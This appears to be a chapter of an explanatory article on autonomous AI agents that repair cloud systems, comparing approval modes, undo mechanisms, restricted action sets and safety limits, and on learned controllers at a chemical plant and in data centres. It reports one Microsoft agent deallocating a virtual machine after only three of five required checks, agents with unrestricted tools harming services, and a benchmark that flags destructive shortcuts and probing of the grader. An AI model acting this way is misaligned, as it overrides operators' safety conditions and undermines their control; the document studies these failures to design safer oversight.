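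According to theautomator's *AWS DevOps Agent*, AWS's plans include steps for checking a repair and guidance on rolling it back. Rolling back through the agent requires further changes, each needing approval, and the agent may be unable to make some of them. For example, reversing Takayama's successful repair would require deleting the new route. AWS's examples of forbidden deletions are larger resources such as servers, tables and storage buckets, so it is unclear whether the agent could delete a route it had added itself.

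### One bad deployment in both products

Suppose a shop releases a new version of its ordering service at 1:30 a.m. The new version has a memory leak, meaning it keeps memory it no longer needs. By 3:47 a.m. memory use has climbed from 42% to 94%, and an alert goes off.

The Azure agent acknowledges the alert, reads the graph of memory use and finds the release in the deployment history. It could restart the service or return it to the previous version. A restart brings memory use back to 42% within a minute or so, and a check made right after would count the repair as a success. But the leak remains, and at the same rate the alert would return in a little over two hours. Microsoft's documentation describes a similar incident with no recent release, where the agent recommends a restart partly because one had worked before, and marks the incident resolved once memory use has fallen. An agent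 that relied on past restarts in the same way here could close the incident several times a night without fixing the leak.

The AWS agent gathers much the same evidence and writes a plan. The on-call engineer has to carry out the plan unless agent actions are turned on, in which case the agent makes each change after the engineer approves it, if AWS supports the operation. If restoring the old version requires starting new servers with a role attached, the agent refuses, and the engineer has to do that step by hand.

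| Setup | Consent needed before the service changes |
|---|---|
| Azure, Reader access, either mode | An administrator lends the agent their permissions |
| Azure, Privileged access, Review mode | An administrator approves the change |
| Azure, Privileged access, Autonomous mode | None |
| AWS, agent actions off | None for the agent, which cannot make the change |
| AWS, agent actions on | An operator approves each change |

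When an agent needs a person's approval to make a repair at night, it still saves time on the diagnosis, but the service stays impaired until that person wakes up and answers. This delay is the main argument for autonomous repair, and the argument is strongest for repairs that do little harm if they are wrong.

### The virtual machine that Microsoft's agent shut down

Microsoft's *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) describes a failure of one of the company's own agents. The agent had instructions to deallocate virtual machines after five safety checks. A virtual machine is a rented server that shares physical hardware with others, and deallocating one shuts it down and frees its share of that hardware. During one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to an earlier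 one in its memory, where deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

Mehta does not report what the machine was doing or whether anyone had to restore it. Deallocation normally leaves a machine's permanent disks intact, so the owner can start it again, but the machine loses everything in its memory and its users have no service until it restarts.

A conventional script would have avoided this mistake by halting when only three of the five required checks passed. Here the requirement was part of the agent's instructions, and the agent judged whether the evidence was good enough. The operator could have used the agent for the diagnosis and put the five checks in ordinary code that would block the command unless all five passed.

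Mehta also writes that every change in production currently waits for human approval, which conflicts with the Autonomous mode in Microsoft's documentation. He may have been describing how Microsoft runs the agent on its own services. Customers can check the mode set in their response plans.

### Layered checks in a very large network

Malik, who works in Azure's networking group, describes a system that goes further than either product. It repairs routers, switches and other network equipment at a cloud provider with millions of customers, often without human involvement.

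Four agents handle each incident. The first classifies the incident and decides whether the system can handle it. The second writes a repair plan, including criteria for success and for giving up. Ordinary code then checks the plan against fixed safety rules. The third agent saves the device's current settings and applies the repair. The fourth compares the device's state with the result predicted in the plan and keeps monitoring it for a set time, called the bake-in period. If the device gets worse, the system restores the saved settings without waiting for human approval. A long enough bake-in period would catch a memory leak that returned after a restart.

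Before any change, the system also predicts how much damage the change could do. It works out which services and customers would suffer if the repair failed, whether spare equipment could carry the load, and whether other work in progress would make matters worse. For example, if two routers share the traffic of one building, the agent may restart one only if the other is healthy and no other team is upgrading it. When the predicted damage exceeds a limit, the system blocks the change and calls an engineer. The prediction depends on an accurate map of the network. If the map still lists a spare router that someone removed last week, the restart passes the check and the building goes offline.

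Each agent has its own identity. Whatever the plan contains, the agent may work only on certain devices or data centres, and the system caps how often it can act and how many devices it can affect at once.

Agents gain authority separately for each type of incident. At first, an agent only gives advice. It can then progress to making repairs that a person reviews afterwards, and later to acting alone. A further level lets it revise its own procedures. Promotion depends on measures such as the success rate, the number of rollbacks and how often people overrule the agent. If failures increase, the system automatically lowers the agent's level.

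How often reviewers overrule an agent is a weak basis for promoting it, because the rate also falls when reviewers approve without checking. An agent that isn't ready could then be promoted.

Malik claims that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood incidents without human intervention, about a hundred times faster than people did. He reports that unnecessary repairs made up less than 5% of cases and none affected customers, that there were no critical incidents, and that no action did more damage than predicted. The text gives no totals for incidents or repairs and does not specify exactly how long the system ran, so a reader cannot check any of these claims.

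The missing totals matter most for the report of zero critical incidents. If one repair in 1,000 caused a critical incident, a system would still have about a 74% chance of a clean record after 300 repairs, but almost no chance after 10,000. The totals also matter for promotion, because an agent could qualify to act alone after a few hundred successes and still be too dangerous.

Malik explains "zero critical incidents" as the safety framework having stopped all potentially harmful actions from reaching production "without appropriate verification". A harmful repair that passed verification would not count against that claim.

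Independent evidence is scarce too. In *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, Balasubramanian (2026) mapped research on the reliability and scalability of cloud systems generally. Of the 1,003 studies whose abstracts showed how they had tested their ideas, only 15.8% used production data or a live deployment. That percentage is approximate because a language model did much of the sorting, under rules set by one author. Balasubramanian lists dependable operation by agents among the main gaps.

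### Which repairs can be undone

Malik's system sorts actions into read-only, low-risk, high-risk and destructive. Where a repair belongs depends largely on what it destroys and on what happens before anyone reverses it. The common repairs run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Repair | Usual way back | When it cannot be fully undone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic shift | Send users back to the original servers | The second site overloads and drops their requests |
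| Scaling | Return to the earlier capacity | Removed servers held unfinished work |
| Restart | None, but the service normally comes back | Memory held data that nobody had saved |
| Configuration change | Put back the saved settings | The new settings had lasting effects while active |
| Failover | Copy the data back and switch again | The standby was missing recent data |
| Schema migration | Run the reverse change or restore a backup | The change discarded data |

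The first two are good candidates for an agent acting alone, at least when scaling means adding capacity. Bilal and colleagues give shifting traffic and switching off the new feature as examples of sensible responses to a release that has slowed a service. Both are equally easy to reverse, but they would still have the agent try either one on a small share of users first.

Restarting a service usually brings it back within a minute, but it also erases the contents of memory, which may be the best evidence of what was leaking. An agent can save a copy of the memory first, though this prolongs the outage.

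Configuration changes vary the most in how easily they can be reversed. Restoring an old timeout setting has no further consequences, but if the agent shortened how long the company keeps its logs, restoring the old value does not bring back logs already deleted. A bad network setting can also cut the agent off from the device, so that it cannot send the command to reverse the change. Engineers guard against this by configuring the device to restore its old settings automatically unless someone confirms the new ones within a few minutes.

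Failover means switching from a main database to a standby copy. Many standbys run slightly behind. If the standby is five seconds behind and an online shop takes 40 orders a second, a sudden switch leaves 200 orders out of the new main database. Those orders may still be on the old one, but customers will soon be placing new orders on the standby, and somebody will have to merge the conflicting records. A planned failover avoids this by pausing new orders until the standby catches up, but an agent responding to a crash may not have that option.

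A schema migration changes the structure of a database. Adding an empty column is easy to reverse, but dropping a column destroys its contents, which then have to be restored from a backup. Even a careful migration gets harder to reverse over time, because the application keeps saving data in the new form. An agent should need a person's approval for a schema migration, however good its diagnosis is.

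The bans on deletion in both products match this ordering only loosely. Failing over a database, shortening log retention and deallocating a virtual machine can each cause a loss that no later command reverses, though none of them is a deletion. The bans can also hinder recovery, because an agent that is allowed to add a server or a route but not delete one cannot remove what it added by mistake. Automatic undo, which the research system STRATUS attempts, requires permission to remove at least what the agent has just added.

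## STRATUS and automatic undo in cloud repair

Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent rely on approval modes and leave most of the undoing to people. STRATUS, a research system from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM, repairs faults without asking for approval and reverses its own failed repairs. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built it around a safety property they call transactional no-regression, which means that a repair attempt must not leave the system worse than it was before.

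### Four agents and a stack of changes

STRATUS repairs applications that run on Kubernetes, software that manages many small programs across a group of machines. Engineers give Kubernetes a description of what should be running, such as three copies of version 2 of the payment program, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the real system to match. It runs each copy in a pod, a unit it can start, stop or replace.

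A detection agent notices a failure, and a diagnosis agent looks for its location and cause. Neither can change anything. The mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out one command at a time. If the repair fails, the undo agent reverses those commands. Ordinary code controls which agent runs next and prevents two of them from making changes at once.

The undo agent follows a fixed procedure. When a command changes a resource, STRATUS records the resource's state on a stack, a list from which a program always takes the newest entry first. If the mitigation agent deletes a pod and then changes a service's settings twice, the undo agent reverses the second settings change, then the first, and then restores the pod. Kubernetes suits this method because many changes are edits to a description. Once the undo agent restores the old description, Kubernetes rebuilds what it describes.

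STRATUS is designed to refuse any command it cannot reverse, or to substitute a reversible one, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It also blocks commands that would wait indefinitely for typed input. With GPT-4o, 10.5% of the agents' commands would otherwise have hung the system.

### The property and its assumptions

STRATUS needs a number for how badly the system is doing. Chen and colleagues define it as a weighted sum:

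severity = (w1 × alerts) + (w2 × broken service commitments) + (w3 × unhealthy machines)

The weights are positive numbers that set how much each kind of trouble counts. A system that is completely unavailable has infinite severity.

Each repair attempt is a transaction, a term from databases for a group of commands that takes effect as a whole or not at all. STRATUS records the state of the system, runs the commands and measures severity again. It keeps the changes if

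severity after the attempt ≤ severity before the attempt

and otherwise undoes all of them. Let b be the severity when the detection agent found the failure. Transactional no-regression then requires that severity(s) ≤ b for every state s of the system outside a repair attempt.

The proof is by induction. Severity starts at b, and reading logs does not change it. An attempt that STRATUS keeps ends no worse than it began, and undoing an attempt returns the system to where it was. No step can therefore take severity above b. The proof rests on three assumptions:

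- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- Each attempt has a maximum number of commands, which is 20 in STRATUS.

It also requires that the system does not get better or worse by itself, a condition Chen and colleagues do not list. A disk may fill up while the diagnosis agent is reading logs, which raises severity even though no repair has gone wrong. Customers may also leave during a bad repair, and the lighter traffic may clear enough alerts for STRATUS to keep the repair.

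### A failed repair and a second attempt

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with four repair plans and their severity scores. Three of the plans start from a severity of 15. Two of those three, one that fails and one that works, can be read as consecutive attempts to repair the same fault. In both, the mitigation agent stops a service, changes the packaged program that the service runs, and starts three copies of the service.

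In the first attempt, the agent picks the wrong package. Severity rises to 24 during the repair and reaches 30 at the end. Because this is higher than the starting severity of 15, STRATUS abandons the attempt. The undo agent works back through the stack, restoring the old package and the old number of copies, and severity returns to 15. The mitigation agent then writes a new plan with the correct package. Severity rises to 22 while the service is down and falls to 11 once the new copies are running, so STRATUS keeps the change.

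The guarantee covers only the values 15 and 11. Chen and colleagues call the values in between hidden because no other agent sees the system during an attempt. But customers use the system throughout, and they would experience the values 24, 30 and 22 as slower pages and failed orders.

One repair from the tests shows why STRATUS checks more than whether the pods are running. A service was configured to start the wrong program. After the first repair, every pod looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. The mitigation agent kept looking, found the wrong program and replaced it, and all 120 requests in the next check succeeded.

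Before it stops, STRATUS checks whether the alert has cleared, whether user requests succeed, and whether the components are healthy. Under the formal rule, it would keep a repair that fixed nothing, as long as severity did not rise. But Chen and colleagues say that in their experiments, STRATUS returns to the original state before it tries another repair.

### Results with and without undo

The researchers tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that inject faults into running demonstration applications. AIOpsLab has 13 repair problems and ITBench has 18. They compared it with the agent that comes with each benchmark and, on AIOpsLab, with two others, Flash and ReAct.

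| Agent | Model | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | GPT-4o | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS | GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 19.4% |
| STRATUS | Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| Benchmark's own agent | GPT-4o | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| Benchmark's own agent | GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | – |
| Benchmark's own agent | Llama 3.3 | 15.4% | 5.7% |
| Flash | GPT-4o | 38.5% | – |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 23.1% | – |

STRATUS was also slower and more expensive than the benchmark's own agent. On AIOpsLab with GPT-4o, it averaged 13.5 minutes and $0.88 per problem, compared with under four minutes and $0.21. Most of the extra time went on retries. STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems, and five or more times on over 30%.

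To find out how much undo contributed, the researchers tested STRATUS with parts removed. With only one attempt allowed, it solved two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and nine when it could do both. Without undo, a failed repair apparently left the cloud system in a state from which the next attempt could rarely succeed.

STRATUS solved nine of 18 ITBench problems both with and without undo. In eight problems, it could clear the alerts just by restarting pods, because the injected fault did not survive a restart, as a real misconfiguration or broken disk usually would. The ITBench score is therefore a poor measure of repair in general, and the only evidence for undo is the six additional problems STRATUS solved with it on AIOpsLab.

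Even that result depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Chen and colleagues got the 69.2% success rate at a temperature of zero. On the same 13 problems, the rate was 51.3% at 0.2 and 33.3% at 0.8.

All of this took place in test systems. Balasubramanian lists STRATUS among several practices for making agents reliable. He notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

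### Where the guarantee ends

The assumption of exact undo fails first for data. In Kubernetes, a program requests disk space through a claim, and in many setups deleting the claim also deletes the disk. An undo agent can recreate the claim from its saved description, but Kubernetes will supply a new, empty disk. The records can be restored only from a snapshot or a backup, as in the database restorations that Kaya and colleagues tested.

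STRATUS should refuse such a deletion because the deletion can't be undone. Its published rules list deleting a namespace, a whole section of a Kubernetes system, as a destructive operation to block. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not catch every destructive command, and that changes affecting an application's own data or the outside world are still hard to undo perfectly. For example, a restarted service may already have emailed customers a second copy of their invoice.

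Undo can also overwrite other people's work. STRATUS prevents its own agents from making changes at the same time, but an engineer or an automatic scaling program may still change the system during a repair. Suppose the agent changes a service's settings at 3:02 a.m., an engineer corrects another line of the same settings at 3:04, and STRATUS abandons its repair at 3:05. If it restores all the saved settings, it also erases the engineer's correction.

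STRATUS can also keep harmful changes because the severity score does not measure every kind of harm. A repair that opens a firewall to the entire internet or switches off monitoring may clear every alert. Severity then falls, and STRATUS keeps the change. Because the undo agent acts only when measured severity has gone up, Chen and colleagues' property does not ensure that anyone will find and reverse side effects that set off no alert. They warn of this risk only for systems without the property.

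Because severity is a weighted sum, a repair can lower it while worsening one of the problems it includes. Suppose an alert counts 1, a broken service commitment 2 and an unhealthy machine 3. A system with six alerts, three broken commitments and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 15. If a repair clears five alerts but breaks two more commitments to customers, severity falls to 14 and STRATUS keeps the repair.

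A score taken right after a repair also misses anything that goes wrong later. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 18 combinations of agent program and model 12 infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each and full administrator rights. The tasks included rebuilding a disk array and recovering a machine that had hung. Average scores ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%, and the best combination completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

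Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on durability (such as whether the repair survived a restart), and only 38.9% of those on cleanup (such as whether the agent had removed what it no longer needed). All 18 combinations left things behind. The three rates come from partly different tasks, so the drop between them is approximate.

InfraBench also scores risk separately from success. After each run, a language model reviews the agent's recorded commands for seven types of danger, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the grading system. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, or 0.16%. If each flag came from a different attempt, about 4% of the 648 scheduled attempts included a flagged command. Gao and colleagues treat a flag as a reason for human review, since it does not prove that harm occurred. Separate checks look for actual damage,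 for example by testing whether the original data is still intact.

### Harder faults in SREGym

STRATUS's first tests used models from 2024 and fairly simple faults. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes several of STRATUS's creators, tested it with newer models on 90 problems, some of which involve failing hardware or several faults at once. The researchers also ran every problem with noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as an unrelated pod restarting. They compared STRATUS with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

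| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without / with noise | Successful repair, without / with noise | Both in one run, without / with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |

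STRATUS had the highest repair rate, 78.5%, which Clark and colleagues attribute to undo and retry. The comparison supports this only weakly, because Claude Code came within three percentage points with the same model, and with noise it did much better than STRATUS. Undo may matter less to a stronger model, which makes fewer bad repairs and may correct them itself.

Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed and repaired the failure in 17.9% of runs on these problems, Claude Code in 28.2% and Codex in 15.4%. All three scored between 57% and 64% on problems taken from the older benchmarks. The figures for the 13 problems are rough because they are based on only 39 runs per agent, three for each problem. With noise, Claude Code's rate on them rose to 48.7%, which is more likely due to chance than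 to any benefit from the noise.

In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally failed to return data. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither proposed checking the disk. In other problems, a brief overload left a service stuck because programs kept resending failed requests. No agent identified both conditions that together kept it stuck.

Agents often repaired faults they had misdiagnosed, succeeding in 22% to 62% of such runs, depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and sometimes it kept trying until something worked. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Undo is most useful for such trial and error, because without it each wrong guess would add a change to a system that is already failing.

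### Separating the planner from the commands

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, criticise STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. Its mitigation agent both decides on a repair and issues the commands. In their system, also called AOI, the Observer agent plans the work but cannot run any command. It sends read-only queries to a Probe and changes to an Executor, which accepts only commands on an approved list. The Executor can ask for one more round of checks before it acts. A fourth agent, the Compressor, condenses the output, and the Observer sees only the condensed version.

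This design applies least privilege inside the system. If a misleading log entry confuses the Observer, the Executor can still run only the commands on its list. However, the list does not prevent an allowed command from being run at the wrong time. The Observer also depends on the Compressor to keep the relevant log line. When a command fails, the Executor analyses the error and writes a corrected command, whereas STRATUS restores the earlier state before trying another repair.

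AOI succeeded in at least one of five runs on 66.3% of 86 AIOpsLab tasks, which include detecting and diagnosing faults as well as repairing them, compared with a reported 41.9% for the best earlier system. An operator with a live fault gets five tries only if the failed ones can be reversed, whereas a benchmark can start each run afresh. In single runs on 63 held-out tasks, AOI with a small open model solved 33.7% before training and 42.9% after. None of these figures measures how much harm the separation of roles prevents.

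### Seven permitted repairs

An agent can also do less damage if it has fewer kinds of action to choose from. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) starts from the microreboot, an older technique in which a repair program restarts only the smallest failing part of an application. This is risky in modern applications because their services depend on one another. In records from the Chinese company Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177.

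Bindschaedler's agents can propose only seven actions: restarting a service, directing traffic away from it, bringing the traffic back, cutting off an unstable dependency, limiting the rate of requests, changing the number of running copies, or returning to an earlier configuration. Each action has a declared reverse, such as removing three copies after adding three, except restarting, which is safe to repeat. A person must give special authorisation for anything irreversible, including a payment or a message to a customer.

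The agents only propose commands. A small trusted program checks each one, runs it and reverses it if a later step fails. It also rejects commands that act on services unrelated to the fault. Ordinary code lists the related services using records of recent requests, so the list may be too short if those records are incomplete. In one analysis, recording half of the requests revealed only 46% of the connections between services.

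Bindschaedler counted a repair as harmful if it made response times or errors more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds. On a demonstration social network, agents with unrestricted command-line tools caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents. Agents limited to the seven actions caused no harm in 30 incidents, or in another 50 when another agent reviewed their plans. That last result is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. In simulated incidents, the harm rate was 77% with unrestricted tools, 24% with the seven actions and 4% with the reviewer added. The agents used GPT-4, and a newer model might do less harm with unrestricted tools.

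Bindschaedler's agents can take only seven actions, so they cannot repair some faults. In the AIOpsLab tests, for example, STRATUS fixed one of two problems in which a database user was missing. None of the seven actions creates a user, so Bindschaedler's agents would probably have had to call a person. Companies can add their own actions if they also define how to reverse them.

The design doesn't make recovery much faster either. The model's reasoning takes about 13 seconds, so using the agent more than doubled the recovery time for services that Kubernetes restarts automatically in 10 seconds.

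In the exposure formula, the list of seven actions reduces the share of mistakes that permissions let through, while STRATUS's undo reduces the share that operators cannot reverse. Bindschaedler suggests that operators could combine the two approaches, but did not test them against each other.

### Isolation in a shared network

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested how the form of an agent's commands affects success and collateral damage, meaning harm to services outside the task. The test network carried traffic for several tenants, customers who share equipment but whose traffic is kept separate. The researchers kept the model and task the same and varied only the interface the agent used to make changes.

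The agent failed in all six runs of one task when it used a raw command line, but succeeded in all six runs, at roughly a tenth of the cost, when it used an interface that accepted requests for a service. Ordinary software behind that interface worked out the changes for each device, checked the result and rolled the changes back if necessary. This agrees with Bindschaedler's finding that agents do better with a few well-defined actions.

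There was no collateral damage with any of the interfaces, even when the researchers injected faults. Bracciale and colleagues credit the isolation between tenants, which is plausible, but they did not run the same tasks on a network without isolation. Each experiment also had only four to 20 runs per interface. Six runs without damage are compatible with a true damage rate of up to about 39%, and 20 such runs with a rate of up to about 14%.

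The contrast with the 90% harm rate on Bindschaedler's social network is probably due in part to what each study counted. Bindschaedler counted harm to the application under repair, whose services call one another constantly, while Bracciale and colleagues counted harm to other tenants' services. Isolation can protect other tenants from an agent's mistake, but the customer whose service the agent is changing still needs a limit on the agent's actions or a working way to undo them.

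## Learned controllers in a chemical plant and in data centres

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI system controls two valves on a distillation column. It can do nothing else, so it is even more restricted than Bindschaedler's agents with their seven permitted repairs. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a score for the results and learns to choose the actions that score well. The finished controller reads a fixed set of measurements and returns a fixed set of settings.

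A language-model agent can compose a command that nobody anticipated or use a credential it happens to find, as the agent at PocketOS did, but a learned controller cannot. Before connecting a learned controller, engineers can list every variable it could set wrongly and limit each one, although a setting within those limits can still be wrong.

### Why operators ran the column by hand

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Distillation separates substances by their boiling points, which is hard here because the product and a byproduct boil at similar temperatures. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the plant heats the column partly with a varying supply of waste heat from other processes. Its author is a vice president of Yokogawa, which makes the plant's control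 system and the AI controller. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly cooling the air.

Much industrial equipment runs on PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which adjusts a valve according to how far and for how long a measurement has been off target, and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control (APC) adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond, and uses it to set the targets for the PID loops. Yokogawa (2022) explains that PID struggles with several disturbances at once, and that APC struggles with rapid evaporation or large changes in the raw material. Staff at the plant had tried and failed to automate the two valves with conventional control. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical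 plant* (2026) reports that operators therefore adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes.

### Training in simulation and 35 days of control

The controller uses an algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. In August 2020, Yokogawa began a project with the chemical company JSR, which owned the plant at the time. Engineers built a simulator of the column from the plant's design information and trained the controller in it, where a bad valve setting could do no harm. Training took only about 30 trials. The engineers then checked the controller against live data from the plant and past operating data, including how it would have responded when problems occurred.

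At first, the controller only suggested settings within the equipment's safe operating range, and an operator decided whether to use them. For six months, operators entered the accepted settings into the control system by hand. A summary of the project that Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency published at this stage lists the amount of material fed into the column, the temperature and the amount of product among the controller's inputs.

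The controller set the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over, and all the product met its specifications. The partners had defined success beforehand as at least 30 days under AI control. The test ended when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. Yokogawa called the test a world first, based on its own survey.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff say they now feel comfortable with it. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and staff would like to narrow that to about 2%.

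JSR's synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. In March 2023, after almost a year of further testing, the new company formally adopted the controller. An article in Control Global, sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that the controller has run for more than four years. The article cites Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials who spoke at a Yokogawa conference.

Four years is much better evidence of reliability than 35 days. If the controller caused one serious problem a year on average, it would still have about a 91% chance of getting through 35 days without one, but only about a 2% chance of getting through four years. However, Sakura reported that there were no "model-related" problems, which leaves out trouble with sensors or valves.

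It is also unclear how well one version of the controller works after the plant is changed. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But the company later said that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the test. The 2023 statement may refer to a different shutdown, or the old version may have been usable but not as good. A controller that needs revision after each shutdown would also need to be checked again each time.

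### What the 40% saving measures

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa reported that the controller cut steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. Their announcement cites no independent measurement, and Yokogawa sells the controller.

A footnote to the announcement limits the comparison to the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level. If a column used ten tonnes of steam an hour, four of them to maintain the level, cutting those four by 40% would save 1.6 tonnes, or 16% of the total. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) reports the figure as a cut of about 40% in steam for the whole column. All four authors work for Yokogawa or a company it owns, but the footnote is more specific and should take precedence.

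Manual control is a fair baseline, since the plant had no automatic alternative that worked. But the saving does not show how FKDPP compares with PID or APC on equipment where those methods work. Sakura said ENEOS had chosen not to replace them there.

### Limits, alarms and interlocks

"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Rules limited the controller's settings, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and an operator could switch the controller off at any time. An interlock is fixed logic, often hard-wired, that blocks an action or shuts equipment down under set conditions. The plant's control system can also work with separate emergency shutdown equipment.

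These protections act at different points. Suppose a column should be half full, and the controller normally keeps it between 45% and 55%. A rule might prevent the controller from opening the inlet valve beyond a certain position. If the level still rises to 65%, an alarm calls the operator, who can take over. At 80%, an interlock closes the inlet, overriding both the controller and the operator. Even if the controller is badly wrong, the column won't overflow as long as the interlock works and its level sensor reads correctly, so the interlock needs a sensor separate from the controller's.

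The plant's interlocks have much the same purpose as the deletion protection that Grigorev turned on at DataTalks.Club, but a controller could not switch off a hard-wired interlock remotely, even if it could send any message to the plant's computers.

The fallback may be the weakest protection at Yokkaichi. Switching off the controller returns the column to its ordinary control system, but that system could never manage the two valves by itself, so an operator has to resume adjusting them. After four years of automatic control, some operators may have little practice at doing so. ENEOS could preserve the skill by scheduling periods of manual operation, though this would give up some of the steam saving.

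### From advice to direct control at Google

Data centres use a lot of energy for cooling, and a bad cooling setting can overheat servers. In 2016, Google introduced an AI system that recommended cooling settings to its operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google then let a new version control the cooling directly in several data centres.

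Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to Google's cloud. Neural networks there predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded any combination whose effects it could not predict with confidence, checked the rest against safety limits set by the operators, and chose the one expected to use the least energy. It sent those settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them.

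The second check, made by the local system, did not depend on the AI or the cloud. It would still reject a dangerous setting if a fault in the AI software both produced that setting and skipped the first check. If the AI violated a limit, control switched automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also leave AI control at any time and return to the fixed rules that had run the cooling before. Unlike the fallback at Yokkaichi, those rules could run the cooling entirely without a person.

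Google kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings as a result. Gamble and Gao report that energy efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later.

Researchers disagree about whether this system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because the system may only have predicted the results of possible settings and picked the best. The distinction matters little for safety, because the limits and the fallback work the same way for either kind of controller.

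### The trial in two commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane Technologies, which provides building control systems, to adapt the method for ordinary buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, the AI controlled the chiller plant, the equipment that cools water for the air conditioning. It could adjust 12 settings, including water temperatures and flow rates.

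The controller had to respect 59 limits on the settings themselves and 24 on later measurements, such as temperatures. Software can guarantee the first kind by never considering a forbidden setting. It can only predict whether a setting will break the second kind. Every five minutes, the controller considered up to 100,000 combinations, and a group of neural networks predicted the effects of each. For an upper limit on a measurement, a combination stayed in the running only if

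average prediction + (caution × disagreement between networks) ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay below 12°C, the networks predict 11.5°C on average, and the caution factor is 1. If their predictions differ by 0.4°C, adding that to the average gives 11.9°C and the combination passes. If they differ by 0.8°C, the total is 12.3°C and it fails. The controller therefore avoided settings whose effects it could not predict well. It then usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest expected energy use, and occasionally tried a less certain one to learn from the result.

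The AI and Trane's fixed rules controlled each building on alternate days for about three months. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. The AI cut energy use by 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building, compared with Trane's rules. This comparison is better than the one at Yokkaichi because both controllers ran the same equipment in the same season. Trane's rules had been improved for the trial, so the saving against an average plant might be larger.

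The limits were hard to write down. Building managers could recognise a bad situation, but had never had to specify every one in advance. Some limits were so tight that even the old fixed rules broke them. Others conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action, so it handed control back to the fixed rules. A missing limit is more dangerous than one that is too tight, which wastes energy but does little harm, because the controller may save energy by doing something harmful that the manager forgot to forbid.

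### Data-centre cooling in 2025 and 2026

Meta has used AI to adjust the airflow in data centres since 2021. Meta (2022) explained that trial and error in a live data centre is risky because one miscalculation could cause a loss of power. Its engineers therefore trained the controller on a simulator of the building's temperature and airflow. At one pilot site, the controller cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, according to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024).

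Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, but gives savings only for the pilot and does not specify whether the controller applies settings without approval. Most of Meta's newest data centres for AI use liquid cooling, so the rollout does not cover them.

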